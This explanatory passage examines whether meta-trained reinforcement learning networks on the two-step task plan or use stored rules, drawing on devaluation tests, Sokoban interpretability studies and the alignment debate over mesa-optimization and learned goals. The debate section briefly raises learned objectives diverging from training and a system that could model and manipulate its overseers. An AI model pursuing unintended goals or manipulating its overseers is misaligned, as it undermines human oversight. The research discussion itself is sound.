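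A system can therefore succeed on the two-step task and fail a devaluation test. Suppose that, as in the single-game experiment, state X gives a gold coin 90% of the time and state Y gives a silver coin 10% of the time. Action A leads to X on 70% of trials and to Y on the other 30%, while action B leads to Y on 70% and to X on 30%. If each coin is worth 1, A has a value of 0.66 and B has a value of 0.34. If gold becomes worthless, A falls to 0.03 and B to 0.07, so a planner that accounts for the coins' worth now chooses B.

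Unlike this planner, a latent-state agent whose rule is to choose A whenever X is probably the state that yields coins would be unaffected by devaluation. Learning that gold is worthless does not change its belief about where coins appear, which is still correct, so it keeps choosing A as often as before. Yet it would have shown the model-based signature throughout the earlier trials.

The opposite case is possible in the experiment with two games. An agent could first check the border and refuse to play for a worthless coin, but otherwise choose between the pictures using only model-free values. It would get a perfect devaluation score without showing any model-based signature.

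By the same arithmetic, B is better than A by only 0.04 in the single-game experiment after gold loses its value, because silver coins are rare. With β at 5, the planner would raise its choices of B from 17% to 55%. This is still below the 60% cutoff that Gillan and colleagues used to label people habitual when they divided participants into two groups to illustrate their results. Some of the people below the cutoff may have been planning with a little randomness. Other participants may have reasoned that only silver counted and chosen B every time, without calculating how often it paid.

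A system can also pass a devaluation test without working through the transitions when it chooses. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review, notes that the successor representation can explain the classic devaluation results as well as model-based control can, because changing the food's value immediately changes the values calculated from it.

A change in the transitions separates a planner from a simple successor learner. Suppose one starting point leads through a middle state to $10, and another leads through a different middle state to $1. The learner then begins several trials from the middle states and finds that their destinations have swapped. A planner can work out that the first starting point now leads to $1, but a simple successor learner still predicts $10 because it has not started there since the swap.

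Practice may also affect the two measures differently. It often makes rats less sensitive to devaluation, but it can make people's model-based choices resistant to distraction. According to *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, the effects differ because people on the two-step task practise a pattern of relationships between actions and rewards, whereas a rat practises one action that always earns the same food. Meta-trained networks practise such patterns far more than any person does.

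The contrast is less certain in people. Oh and Collins note in *Computational insights from a novel habit induction protocol* (2025) that human experiments have typically failed to show that more practice reduces sensitivity to devaluation. They also cite all three studies above as signs that many habit tasks measure goal-directed control better than habit.

### Why the same people might do well on both

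Two tests can correlate because both depend on some other ability. An ability that correlates at 0.55 with each test will produce a correlation of about 0.30 between them, even if nothing else connects them. That would be enough to explain the result of the two-game experiment.

Memory could help explain the link between the two measures. A planner on the two-step task has to remember the transitions and recent rewards, and a participant in the animal-picture task has to remember which outcomes the researchers crossed out. Sjoerds and colleagues also tested their participants' visual short-term memory. Scores on this test had a rank correlation of 0.43 with sensitivity to devaluation and 0.31 with the strength of model-based values, although the second correlation was not quite significant.

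How much memory explains the link between the two tests depends on the analysis. Allowing for memory reduces the rank correlation from 0.43 to about 0.35, and the raw-score correlation from 0.23 to about 0.07. The researchers' own analysis of the raw scores suggested that memory partly explained the link, but their formal test of this was not significant (p = 0.19). The sample of 25 people is too small to settle the question.

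People who never learned which response earns which outcome cannot respond correctly to devaluation, however much they care about the outcome. *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control* cites an earlier study in which this knowledge correlated at 0.61 with performance on the crossed-out-outcome task. The two-step task likewise requires people to learn where each choice leads. The two tests may therefore overlap mainly because both require knowing what actions bring about, which is only half of the definition of goal-directed control.

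The single-game experiment is the best evidence that the link reflects more than a general ability. It applied devaluation to the same choices whose learning it had measured, and the result remained after controlling for how well people understood the instructions. But it did not control for working memory or manipulate how people learned. A stronger experiment would use a distracting task to reduce model-based learning of some choices but not others, then test whether each person responded less to devaluation for the choices learned under distraction.

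### Whether the link would hold in a trained network

A correlation between people describes how abilities vary within a population whose members have much else in common. One thing they share is years of experience with changing wants. They get hungry and full, and they know that a coin they cannot keep is useless. A person with this experience who also knows where an action leads can respond sensibly when the outcome loses its value.

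A network trained only on the usual two-step task lacks that experience. Every reward it receives during training is worth the same, so it gains nothing from representing a reward's worth separately from the chance of getting it. It can track accurately where rewards appear without storing any information about what they are worth. The network could therefore lack the knowledge of outcomes that may connect the two tests in people, even if its model-based signature is stronger than any person's.

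Experimenters also could not simply give such a network the human test. Its single reward signal does not distinguish gold coins from silver, and it has no input indicating that one type has lost its value. Researchers would have to add both kinds of information and train the network to use them. If that training covered every combination of rewarded state and worthless coin, the network could just learn the best action for each combination. A fairer test would first use a simpler task to train the network that a particular coin can become worthless, then devalue that coin for the first time in the two-step task, without showing any further rewards.

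The closest existing work is by Moskovitz and colleagues, who trained the same network design separately on the two-step task and on their lever-pressing test. Neither task devalued the reward. They also trained an agent to navigate to whichever of two locations a cue named, and the cue named one location more often than the other. The intact agent could go to the less common goal, but when the researchers disabled its control network, it went to the more common one regardless of the cue. This task is closer to a change in value because the cue determines which location is worth reaching. But the agent had practised with both cues, so it did not have to work out how a new change in value should affect its choices.

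Researchers have often simulated devaluation in models of animal brains. For example, in *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation*, Mannella, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2016) built a simulated neural system in which a lever activates a representation of the food associated with it, and the animal's current hunger or fullness sets that food's value. Such models show one way a system could pass a devaluation test, but not that training on the two-step task would produce anything similar.

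Language models are easier to test because an experimenter can tell them in words that a coin is now worthless. But their training text also contains many examples of people avoiding worthless things. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, warn that a model may give a human-like response because its training text makes that response likely, without sharing the human process behind it. None of the 43 studies they audited ruled this out. They propose asking models from other developers to predict the result beforehand. If those models can predict it from the prompt, the result cannot show whether the tested model shares the human process or is continuing familiar text.

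A language model could almost certainly predict how people respond to devaluation, so if it avoided a coin it had been told was worthless, that would not establish that it responds to devaluation for the same reasons as a person. It would still show that the model's choices depend on an outcome's stated value, which the two-step task cannot show.

A model's stated preferences cannot replace a devaluation test. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gave seven language models pairs of writing and translation tasks that were identical except for what would happen if the work succeeded, such as how many lives it would save. Judges who could not see the promised outcomes compared the quality of the work. As the title indicates, the models did not do better work for the outcomes they preferred. The study did not teach the models an action and then devalue its outcome, but it shows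 why a devaluation test has to measure what a model does after the value changes, as well as what it says the outcome is worth.

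## Whether the pattern shows planning towards a goal inside the agent

Researchers agree that meta-trained networks make the choices usually interpreted as looking ahead, but they disagree about what happens inside the networks. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, joined the debate because the training algorithm contains no planner. If ordinary training produced planning anyway, it might also give networks goals that nobody chose.

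The pattern has three main interpretations. The network may have learned model-based control, it may infer a hidden state and apply a stored rule, or the distinction between model-based and model-free control may be too coarse to classify the network.

### Control defined by what it does

An agent can be said to have model-based control if its choices depend on where its actions lead and what it will find there, whatever mechanism produces those choices. Similarly, a thermostat controls a room's temperature whether it contains a metal strip or a computer chip. The 2016 and 2018 networks meet this standard on their training task. Their choices depend on the transitions in the sense that the same networks, trained with action A leading mostly to Y, would have learned to choose A after a reward in Y. Psychologists also call rats goal-directed because of how they press levers, without first finding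 a plan in the rat's brain.

The 2018 prediction errors closely matched those of a model-based reference, which is consistent with this interpretation. However, they came from the network's value output, which does not choose the action and is used only during training; Alver and Precup discard it afterwards. A network could therefore estimate values accurately and still choose actions by a rule that doesn't use them.

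A standard based on behaviour also has to specify which situations count. With fixed transitions, as in both experiments, a planner and an agent with the right stored rule make the same choices, so both would have model-based control under a standard that counted only those situations. The comparison with rats fails because a devaluation test puts the rat in a situation it has not practised.

### An inferred state and a stored rule

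On this interpretation, the network infers the latent state and takes the action that training linked to that belief, without comparing possible futures when it chooses. The transitions determined those links during training, so knowledge of them is built into the frozen weights.

There is good evidence for the inference. The two-step agents' phase portraits resemble a Bayesian observer's, and networks meta-trained on other tasks show a similar resemblance. Rabinowitz (2019), in *Meta-learners' learning dynamics are unlike learners'*, compared meta-trained LSTMs with ordinary learners on two kinds of regression and a bandit task. The ordinary learners learned a task's structure in stages, while the LSTMs learned almost all of it at once, as Bayesian inference would. Alver and Precup also cite an experiment in which another group gave a meta-trained agent the output of a separate network that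 estimated beliefs about the task. This did not change the agent's final behaviour, as one would expect if the agent already had this information.

Another experiment in *Learning to reinforcement learn* shows how a stored rule can look farsighted. The agent had five pulls on a bandit like the one described earlier, in which an eleventh arm pays between 0.1 and 1 point but reveals which of the other ten pays 5 instead of 1. An agent that tried the ten ordinary arms until it found the best one would average 11 points. An agent that pulled the eleventh arm first and then the 5-point arm would average 20.55, despite earning less on the first pull. The trained network did the latter. But the informative arm was the same in every episode, so training only had to establish the habit of pulling it first. The training algorithm had already taken later rewards into account, so the network did not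 need to work out the benefit again.

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, describe how training can replace deliberation with direct responses. They give an agent "thought actions", which bring no reward and do not affect the world, but can switch the agent to a better policy. In their example, an agent in a corridor starts with one policy for walking away from the goal and another for walking towards it. After one round of improvement, the agent learns to switch policies before walking. After four rounds, it skips the switch when it is near the goal, and after ten it never needs it. They prove that, under their assumptions, the best possible policy never takes a thought action, because thinking delays the reward.

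This does not show that the two-step networks stopped planning. Hanna and Corrado's thought actions each take a time step, but calculations within a network's normal step add no delay, so delay would not lead training to remove them. The stored rule is the simpler explanation of the two-step results, but no published analysis has ruled out that the networks compare possible futures internally.

### Between planning and a stored rule

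The 2016 paper predicts that many learned procedures will fall between model-free and model-based control, because training exploits whatever stays the same across tasks. The two-step task shows why the boundary between the two can disappear. The planning agent described earlier, which first infers the good state, values A above B by 0.36(2b − 1), where b is the probability it assigns to X being good. The 0.36 is the product of two differences of 0.6, one from the transitions and one from the rewards. A planner multiplies these differences on every trial, but a network could get the same answer from a single connection of strength 0.36 between its belief and its choice. Because the two differences never change, there may be no fact about whether this connection carries out the planning or stores its result.

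If the transitions could also change, the agent would need a second belief, c, that A usually leads to X. When the two beliefs are independent, the difference in value becomes

0.36(2b − 1)(2c − 1)

A single fixed connection cannot multiply two changing quantities, so the network would have to combine them during the task. Researchers could look for that calculation in its activity.

It is therefore more useful to ask which parts of the task the network can update than whether it is model-based overall:

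| Part of the task | Changed during training? | Where the network needs to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Which state is good | Yes | In its activity, which changes after each outcome |
| Where A and B lead | No | In its weights, as part of a fixed rule |
| How much a reward is worth | No | Nowhere separate from the chance of reward |

This makes the "grey area" more precise, since a network can adapt when the rewards move but not when its actions start to lead somewhere else. Planning is still a useful category, because some networks trained without a planner do represent and revise sequences of future actions.

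### The alignment debate

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimization" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* for cases in which a trained model is itself an optimizer. They defined an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents, which excludes a network that behaves well without such a search. They were concerned that the trained model's objective might differ from the one used in training.

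A year later, Adam Scholl's *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* (2020) brought the meta-training results to a wide alignment audience. Botvinick, who led neuroscience research at DeepMind, had described in an interview how a second learning algorithm emerged from the first. Scholl listed three conditions for this: a system with memory, a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains its weights, and a series of similar tasks. One reader called the result evidence that mesa-optimization was likely and hard to avoid.

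Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, objected in the post's comments that this was basic reinforcement learning theory. When an agent cannot see everything it needs to know, a good policy has to depend on what has happened so far. An agent facing unfamiliar bandits will try the arms and then choose the better one, much as an agent playing Pong looks at the ball before moving. Shah thought the result was practically no evidence that a network's weights encode a search algorithm. The reader who had been impressed became less sure, and a moderator who had featured the post withdrew most of the endorsement.

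Hubinger agreed with Shah that the result was not evidence about the internal structure of models, and so not really evidence of mesa-optimization. This puzzled Scholl, because Hubinger and colleagues had described DeepMind's work and a similar OpenAI project as the closest that existing research had come to producing mesa-optimizers. The two statements are compatible, since the closest example can still fail to meet the definition.

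Scholl's reply to Shah relied on DeepMind's results from the two-step task. Scholl read them as favouring look-ahead planning, which sounded like search. This was the most direct argument for search in the exchange, but Scholl left out the DeepMind researchers' suspicion that their network was model-free.

Scholl also argued that if the prefrontal cortex learns in the way DeepMind proposed, and if it searches, then larger networks trained similarly might learn to search too. This argument doesn't require the small networks to search already, but it does depend on both assumptions about the brain. The differences between trained networks and rats on the two-step task weaken the first assumption.

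Another commenter, Nevan Wichers, suggested that a network could solve some of these tasks with a simple heuristic, such as usually picking the image that had recently earned the most. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that meta-trained networks do more than this, because their activity tracks the information a Bayesian agent would need, which a fairly simple decision rule could then use. This is a good answer to the claim that the networks only repeat what worked, but inference followed by such a rule does not require search.

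Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, at first considered the result significant evidence that mesa-optimization was common in existing systems, but later considered it weak evidence. Demski still came to expect more problems with learned goals, partly because a system can be dangerous without searching. Like a thermostat, it might steer towards an outcome by responding to its situation without comparing plans. Demski worried more about a learned reinforcement learning algorithm than about a collection of thermostat-like rules, because the algorithm could adapt to new situations.

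The two-step result also played a part here. Demski noted that the learned algorithm might be model-based even though the training algorithm was not, which would be a step towards a system that could model its overseers and manipulate them. The experiment gives little support for a step towards such a system, because the network had at most a model of two actions and two states.

### Adapting, searching and having a goal

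Much of the disagreement came from failing to distinguish between adapting to a new episode, searching through possible futures, and having a goal that the agent would pursue elsewhere. An agent can adapt without searching, and it can search without having such a goal.

The two-step experiments most clearly show **adaptation within an episode**, since the frozen networks still had to discover which state was good. In another 2016 experiment, a network had to find out which of two pictures was rewarded. It could do this even with pictures it had never seen in training, although the structure of the task stayed the same. From the second trial of each episode, it always chose the rewarded picture.

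Demski used the weather to show how gradually prediction can become learning. A system built on the rule that rain always lasts two days can predict a second rainy day after the first. If the length of rainy spells varies, it has to use more of the recent weather. If the patterns themselves keep changing, a good predictor starts to look like a general learning algorithm. The two-step network is near the simple end of this range, because it only has to track which of two conditions it is in.

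**Searching over futures** means representing what different actions would lead to and comparing the results before choosing. The two-step pattern is weak evidence for this. Suppose someone gives a network a 50% chance of being an ordinary model-free learner, a 40% chance of using inference and a stored rule, and a 10% chance of searching. If the choices rule out the model-free learner and fit the other two equally well, both remaining chances double, to 80% for the stored rule and 20% for search, so search is still much less likely.

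Even if a network did search on this task, it would only have to compare two actions with two possible destinations each. That search would be weak evidence of whether the network could construct a longer plan.

**Having a goal that persists across situations** requires still more. Demski suggests in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* that a system has a goal in a mechanistic sense only if it represents that goal as the common purpose behind its strategies. A network without such a representation might misbehave in one situation, but there would be little reason to expect its mistakes elsewhere to serve the same end. Demski does not think systems without explicit goals are therefore safe, since they could still steer towards a bad outcome.

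The two-step result provides almost no evidence that the network represents winning as something to pursue in other tasks. Once the weights are frozen, the reward reaches the network only as an input that helps it identify the good state. If the experimenters had reported every win to the network as 0 and every loss as 1, while still training it to win, it could have learned to make exactly the same choices.

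### A network that plans

There is evidence of internal planning in a network trained without an explicit planner. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes cannot be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. A single 8-by-8 level could have up to 38 million arrangements of four boxes and a player, and the agent faces many levels, so storing a response for each situation would be far less practical than in the two-step task.

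The agent is a recurrent network that performs three rounds of computation before each move. Bush and colleagues required evidence that it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to choose actions. They tested this in three stages:

1. **Finding the plan.** They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the agent's future moves from its activity. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. They did far better than probes that saw only the board.
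2. **Watching it develop.** The agent extended routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and sometimes replaced a route that was blocked. When the researchers made it wait for five steps before moving, the plans they decoded became more accurate.
3. **Changing it.** In levels with a short route and a long one, they altered the agent's activity to discourage the short route and encourage the long one. When they changed the agent's own path, it solved the level by the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they altered. Random changes of similar size achieved this in 28% to 34%. For the path of a box, the figures were 56% to 81% and 4% to 32%.

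The strongest evidence comes from changing the agent's internal activity, because this shows that the plan affects what the agent does. The evidence that the agent evaluates plans is weaker and comes mostly from individual examples.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, filled part of this gap by examining the weights of a similar Sokoban network. Some connections extend a route by one square in the direction of a move, so they contain part of a model of where moves lead. Obstacles produce negative signals that travel back along a route and remove it, which lets another route replace it. When two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other.

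The same methods would be harder to interpret in the original two-step networks. If Y is always the likely result of choosing B, a probe that seems to detect a prediction of Y might only be detecting that the network is about to choose B. Researchers would need to alter whatever in the network seems to represent where B leads and see whether its choice changed, preferably after training it on tasks in which the transitions vary.

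Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that their network is a mesa-optimizer that acts in an environment. Their case is much stronger than the case for the two-step networks, but the network's objective is only partly explicit. Training penalised every move by 0.1 points, yet the signals that represent routes do not measure a route's length. The network usually takes short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this tendency to make it take the longer of two routes.

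Evidence that the network's goal would persist elsewhere is also limited. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in levels with extra boxes and targets. Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the connections that their network uses to extend routes, which enabled it to solve a 40-by-40 level after training on 10-by-10 boards. In both cases, the task was still to push boxes onto the same kind of target, so the results do not show what either network would pursue in a different game.
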